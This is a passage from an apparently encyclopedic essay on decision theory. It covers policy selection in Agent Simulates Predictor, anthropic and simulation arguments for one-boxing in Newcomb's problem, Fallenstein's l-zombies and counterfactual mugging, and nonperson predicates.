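The policy in the third row makes the agent and the predictor behave like two bounded FairBots. The agent one-boxes exactly when the predictor finds a short enough proof that the agent one-boxes, and by the bounded Löb theorem such a proof exists when k is above some threshold. This agent runs the predictor to the end, learns the verdict, and still gets $1,000,000, so knowing the verdict does no harm in itself. An agent loses money if it waits for the verdict and then picks the best reply to it, because that always puts it in the second row. The last row is the contrary agent.

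*Policy selection* means choosing a row before calculating the verdict, using little enough computation that the predictor can follow the choice. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* among the main posts on the subject. The agent can keep thinking afterwards, as long as its later thoughts don't change the policy. If the problem also requires the agent to report the predictor's verdict, an agent that treats its whole output as one decision has to run the predictor before it can answer. It could instead split the output in two, first deciding which boxes to take and then running the predictor to complete the report. A working agent would need a way to decide which parts of its output to settle early.

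The agent would also need some way to tell that an early choice is worthwhile. One proposal is for it to start by practising on smaller problems of the same kind, in which programs read each other's code and then act. It could learn from these that being predictable leads to better results in some problems, and commit early when it meets one. If it learns this only after the predictor has finished, two-boxing is probably the best it can do.

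Policy selection requires a way to judge policies before the proofs are available, and *logical induction* provides one. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it can't yet prove or refute, and revises them as it calculates. The probabilities work like market prices at which no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. An agent can use the inductor's early probabilities to choose a policy and its later, more accurate ones to carry the policy out.

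The predictor can also be a logical inductor. It can predict an agent without running it or finding a proof, by learning from similar programs whose outputs it has already worked out. If a thousand smaller agents of the same design have one-boxed, it may assign a high probability to the next one doing the same. It can therefore be accurate the first time it predicts an agent, and it can account for a decision the agent makes early in its deliberation, even if the predictor runs far more slowly than the agent.

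The predictor may be unreliable for some much faster agents, since they could behave like the contrary agent, but an agent that profits from being predictable has no reason to do so. A better objection to assuming reliability is that the agent needs some way to know the predictor is reliable on their first encounter. It presumably has to learn this from experience, perhaps with many predictors, and then ordinary learning may be enough. Suppose the predictor sees the agent's state before each round and simulates the agent whenever that takes little enough computation. The agent can learn that the box is full if it avoids long calculations and one-boxes, and it will come to one-box without any special rule about committing early.

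That explanation works only if the agent cares enough about later rounds. In the last round it expects to play, an agent that learns this way has no future reward to protect, so it will take both boxes. The predictor can foresee this and leave the box empty. If both know which round is last, the same reasoning can extend back to earlier rounds. An agent that settles its policy early avoids this problem because being predictable also benefits it in the current round.

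## Whether the agent could find itself inside the prediction

An agent that commits to a policy early can benefit from being predictable. A causal reasoner without such a policy normally takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but it may have a reason to take only one if it could be the simulation that the predictor is running.

### The player who may be a simulation

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) thinks the predictor in Newcomb's problem would have to measure the player's brain and simulate the player's thoughts to be so accurate, because any memory can affect a person's choice. If the simulation is conscious, players can't tell whether they are in front of the real boxes or in the simulation.

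The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached the same idea independently in 2005, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. His player remembers a counsellor called Andrew, Camp Kirkville and a candy bar, counts 27 letters in the three names, and takes one box because 27 is odd. Aaronson argues that anyone who can reliably predict such a choice could also predict everything else about the player, and must be running a simulation detailed enough to be a second copy of the player.

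A contributor to the discussion of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* explains that the player may be acting before the predictor decides whether to fill the box, so the argument doesn't need backward causation. Neal uses the same idea to answer Nozick, who pointed out that a friend who could see into both boxes would advise taking both. A simulated player may have no such friend, and a friend who understood the situation would advise taking only one box.

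Let p be the player's credence in being the simulation, and suppose the player cares about what the real player wins. One-boxing then has two possible effects:

- In the simulation, it gets the real player $1,000,000 more.
- In front of the real boxes, it costs $1,000.

The expected gain from one-boxing is 1,000,000p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars, which is positive when p is above 1/1,001, or about 0.001. At p = 0.5 the gain is $499,500. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give the same figure in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* FQxI's *Outside the Box* quotes the physicist Patrick Hayden's version of the argument, in which players should always assume that they are the simulation, but any p above 1/1,001 is enough to favor one-boxing.

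The argument for one-boxing requires the simulated player to care about the real one, because a player who cares only about money in their own hands gains nothing by one-boxing in the simulation. Neal suggests that the player might feel sympathy or plan to give the money to charity, while Aaronson assumes that the goal is to maximize the real player's winnings. A little concern is enough. At p = 0.5, one-boxing is the better choice if the player values a dollar for the real player at more than a tenth of a cent of their own.

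The simulation's output also has to determine what is in the box, which it didn't for the machine that ran A and then tossed a coin.

### How likely is the player to be simulated?

Philosophers disagree about the value of p when the predictor only sometimes runs a simulation. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor that tosses a coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. On heads, it fills the box at random. The predictor is therefore right 75% of the time, and on average one-boxers receive $750,000 and two-boxers $251,000.

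The agent runs twice on tails and once on heads. *Halfers* hold that the agent learns nothing about the coin from finding itself in front of two boxes, because this happens however the coin lands. They give tails a probability of 1/2 and split it equally between the two runs, so p is 1/4. *Thirders* give each of the three possible runs the same probability, so p is 1/3. One-boxing gains $249,250 for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder.

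The disagreement matters only near the threshold. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random. Judged before the game, one-boxing is the better policy if s is above 0.001. The thirder's p is s/(1 + s), which passes 1/1,001 at the same point. The halfer's p is s/2, which passes it only when s is about 0.002. Between those two values of s, a causal reasoner who is a halfer chooses the worse policy. This agrees with a 1997 theorem by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. If the world depends on an agent only through exact copies, the policy that is best in advance is always compatible with causal reasoning and a general form of thirding.

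### When the predictor uses a proof

Neal challenges anyone who takes Newcomb's problem seriously as a paradox to hint at how a predictor could be so accurate without simulation or backward causation. Prediction by proof meets this challenge when the player is a program. For example, the four-line proof about the Counter always predicts it correctly without running it.

An agent that knows the predictor used such a proof can rule out being inside the predictor, so its probability p of being there is 0. One-boxing then gets it $1,000 less than taking both boxes, so a causal reasoner goes back to taking both. The predictor can usually prove that the agent will do this, and leaves the opaque box empty.

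The argument from logical dependence is unaffected, because the prediction would still have been different if the agent's output had been different. Cooper and colleagues point out that the two arguments differ even when there is a simulation. A possibly simulated agent influences either its own act or the prediction, whereas on the logical account its output influences both. With an accurate simulator, the gain from one-boxing on the logical account is therefore $999,000, twice the $499,500 above.

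Writing out some proofs, such as the Comparer's natural proof, involves running the agent, at least in outline. If the Comparer could wonder where it was after calculating $990,000, it could not rule out being inside a predictor that writes that proof, but it could rule out being inside one that only compares 0.99 with 0.5005, because that predictor never calculates $990,000.

An agent may also be unsure how the predictor works. The thirder's calculation implies that a causal reasoner one-boxes if it thinks the chance that the predictor simulates it is greater than one in a thousand. If the predictor is actually a prover and can prove that the agent one-boxes, the agent gets $1,000,000 even though its reason for one-boxing was mistaken.

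A reader of Aaronson's post noticed that the argument could undermine itself. Once the argument is well known, a predictor only has to check whether players know and accept it, without simulating them. Players who realise this no longer have a reason to think they may be simulated, so the case for two-boxing applies again.

Aaronson replies to such objections that a player could *choose* to base the decision on any memory. This shows that a predictor able to handle every player must be able to follow any train of thought, but not that it must reproduce the thoughts of the player it faces. If a program's code will make it count the letters in those three names, the predictor can add 13, 6 and 8 and prove that the program one-boxes, without simulating any memory of the camp.

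Aaronson also defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your behaviour, so a proof that predicts the player counts as another copy of the player. This definition seems too broad, for the same reasons that count against treating anything with the right output as a run of the agent's code. A player who sees two boxes has good evidence that they are not part of a proof.

### Identifying with the prediction anyway

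Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even if nobody simulates the agent. If the agent believes that something will act exactly as it does, it could treat that thing as an exact copy of itself. This would restore the argument for prediction by proof. The theory of credences they develop doesn't require simulation.

However, the theory leaves the agent's credences partly open. With an accurate predictor, the agent may give probability 1/2 to being the prediction and assume that its choice would then settle what is in the box, which gives one-boxing an expected advantage of $499,500. It may instead give probability 2/3 and assume that its choice has half as much effect, which gives an advantage of $333,000. Because the credence can vary this freely, it is hard to interpret as the chance of being in a particular place. It makes more sense as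 a device that lets causal reasoning recommend the best policy.

The theory also requires the prediction to change smoothly as the agent's probability of one-boxing changes. A cautious prover violates this condition because it fills the box for an agent that is certain to one-box but leaves it empty for an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.999. A prover could avoid this jump by proving the agent's probability of one-boxing and filling the box with that probability.

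### Minds that never run

In Newcomb's problem the agent eventually runs, even if the predictor never runs it. But a predictor could also prove what an agent *would* do in a situation that never arises, and act on the answer. Benja Fallenstein considered such agents in 2014 and described the *l-zombie*, or "logical zombie", a mind that would be conscious if anyone ran its program, but nobody ever does. The name echoes the philosophers' *p-zombie*, which behaves exactly like a person but has no conscious experience. Fallenstein doubts that any l-zombies exist, since an infinite universe probably contains every physically possible brain, but she finds the idea useful for thinking about evidence.

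A person can reason, "I have experiences, so I am not an l-zombie," but an l-zombie's program would produce the same sentence if it ran. If this made the reasoning worthless, people would have to conclude that they are almost certainly l-zombies, because most possible minds never run in a universe of limited size. Fallenstein rejects that conclusion. If everyone accepts the reasoning, everyone who actually has the thought is right. The l-zombies would be wrong, but usually nothing in the world depends on what they would think.

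### Counterfactual mugging

In *counterfactual mugging*, it matters whether the agent could find itself inside the prediction. In the usual version, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 after tails. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100.

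Fallenstein uses higher stakes and a coin that lands heads only once in a thousand tosses. After heads, the predictor announces the result and lets the agent choose whether to save or destroy humanity. After tails, the predictor doesn't ask the agent, and does the opposite of what it predicted the agent would choose after heads.

| What the agent would choose after heads | Heads (1 in 1,000) | Tails (999 in 1,000) |
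|---|---|---|
| Save humanity | Humanity survives | Humanity dies |
| Destroy humanity | Humanity dies | Humanity survives |

An agent that takes the announcement as evidence concludes that the coin landed heads and chooses to save humanity. This policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving humanity, while the opposite policy has a 999 in 1,000 chance.

One argument for the opposite policy is that an agent expecting the offer would commit itself in advance. Fallenstein rules out this argument by supposing that the coin was tossed a million years ago and that tails would have turned the star system Alpha Centauri purple. Anyone who has seen Alpha Centauri has always known that the coin landed heads, so they never had a reason to commit. In 2010 she thought this was a good reason to choose saving humanity.

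By 2014 she had changed her mind. If the coin landed tails, the agent who sees an ordinary Alpha Centauri never exists, but the predictor still acts on what that agent would choose. The agent's program is the same mathematical object whether the coin landed heads or tails, and in both cases it would conclude "I exist, so the coin landed heads." She infers that the agent must not treat its own existence as evidence when it decides, and should choose destruction. She still accepts "I exist" as a *belief*, so she thinks the agent should make the choice with sadness, since anyone who actually feels anything about it lives in the world that is about to end.

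Another of her cases shows how updating on its own existence can also lead an agent to act as if it could affect something it can't. In a milder version, humanity has an even chance of survival, which the agent can't affect. A predictor that is right 99% of the time hands the agent a button that costs $100 to press. It does so only if humanity has survived and it predicted a press, or if humanity has died out and it predicted no press. Once the agent has the button, the probability that humanity has survived is 99% if the agent presses it and 1% if it doesn't. An agent that compares these probabilities pays the $100, even though pressing has no effect on humanity's survival. An agent that compares policies doesn't press, because humanity has the same 50% chance of survival under both.

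Despite such cases, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining updating with evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by the outcomes they are evidence for. One of Fallenstein's readers suggests that an agent might instead care less about worlds in which it never exists. If a fair-coin mugging offers $101 against a cost of $100, an agent that gives the world with the $101 even 1% less weight values that money at $99.99 and refuses to pay. Its refusal would reflect what it values and need not be an error in its reasoning.

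### Objections to l-zombies

Some readers repeat the interpreter argument, replying that consulting an unrun mind brings it into existence. The argument fails for a proof by invariant but holds for a predictor that simulates the agent. Suppose that in the mugging, the predictor runs the agent before each toss and tells it that the coin landed heads. In a thousand games, the agent then hears "heads" in a thousand simulated runs and, on average, one real run. An agent that hears "heads" should therefore think that it is almost certainly simulated, in which case choosing destruction will almost certainly save humanity. So an agent that updates on its own existence agrees with Fallenstein if the predictor simulates it, but disagrees if the predictor uses a proof.

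Another reply is that a program that never runs reaches no conclusions, so it can't be wrong, just as a calculator that nobody switches on never shows that 6 + 9 is 15. One reader argues that calling an l-zombie mistaken mixes two suppositions, because it would reach its conclusion only if it ran, and the conclusion would then be true. This seems correct, but the advice about the mugging doesn't depend on anyone holding a false belief. As someone answered, π has a 10^100th digit whether or not anybody calculates it, and a program has an output in the same sense. The predictor needs only a theorem about that output. What the agent would return after hearing "heads" determines what happens after both results of the toss, so the agent has to choose with both in mind.

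Others consider the notion empty, since an agent could not learn from anything it observes whether it is an l-zombie. One of them adds that we are all just computations and that none of us ever runs. Fallenstein would agree that there is no test from the inside. Someone outside could check by inspecting the predictor's computer, given an account of what running a program involves. If every rock ran every program, there would be no l-zombies. The notion also assumes that consciousness requires a run, so anyone who thinks unrun computations are conscious will have no use for it.

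### Predicting people without creating them

If a detailed simulation of a person is conscious, a predictor that runs one creates someone each time it predicts a person's choice, and ending the simulation would be a serious thing to do to that person. A reader of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked why the predictor wouldn't end the simulation as soon as it had its answer.

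*Nonperson Predicates* (Yudkowsky, 2008) raises this problem for an artificial intelligence that models the people around it. The model that predicts someone most precisely may be detailed enough to be a person too, though not necessarily the same one. Yudkowsky says that a detailed model of him would think it was him, even if it wasn't.

A *nonperson predicate* is a test that returns 1 for every computation that is a person, and either 0 or 1 for anything else. If it returns 0, running the computation does not create a person. The test may also return 1 for many harmless computations, just as a cautious prover leaves the box empty for some one-boxers.

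When the test doesn't clear a model, a predictor might still reason abstractly about what the model would do. One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed this, and another replied that the reasoning would have to pass the test as well. Whether it could pass depends on what counts as an instance, assuming that an instance of a person's program is a person:

- By Chalmers's condition, a proof by invariant creates nobody. Calculating a person's whole trace line by line does create someone, even if the predictor calls the result a proof.
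- If only the states of the actual run matter, even a blind search could create people, because it checks trace-like proofs.
- If only input and output matter, anything that reliably gives a person's responses is a person, so there is no harmless way to predict someone completely.

Chalmers's condition is the most plausible of these, and it allows harmless prediction in principle, but it is unclear how often such prediction would be possible for human beings. A predictor may need only a short proof for someone who one-boxes out of habit, but predicting someone who thinks for an hour and could be swayed by any of a hundred memories may require a proof that goes through most of that thinking.
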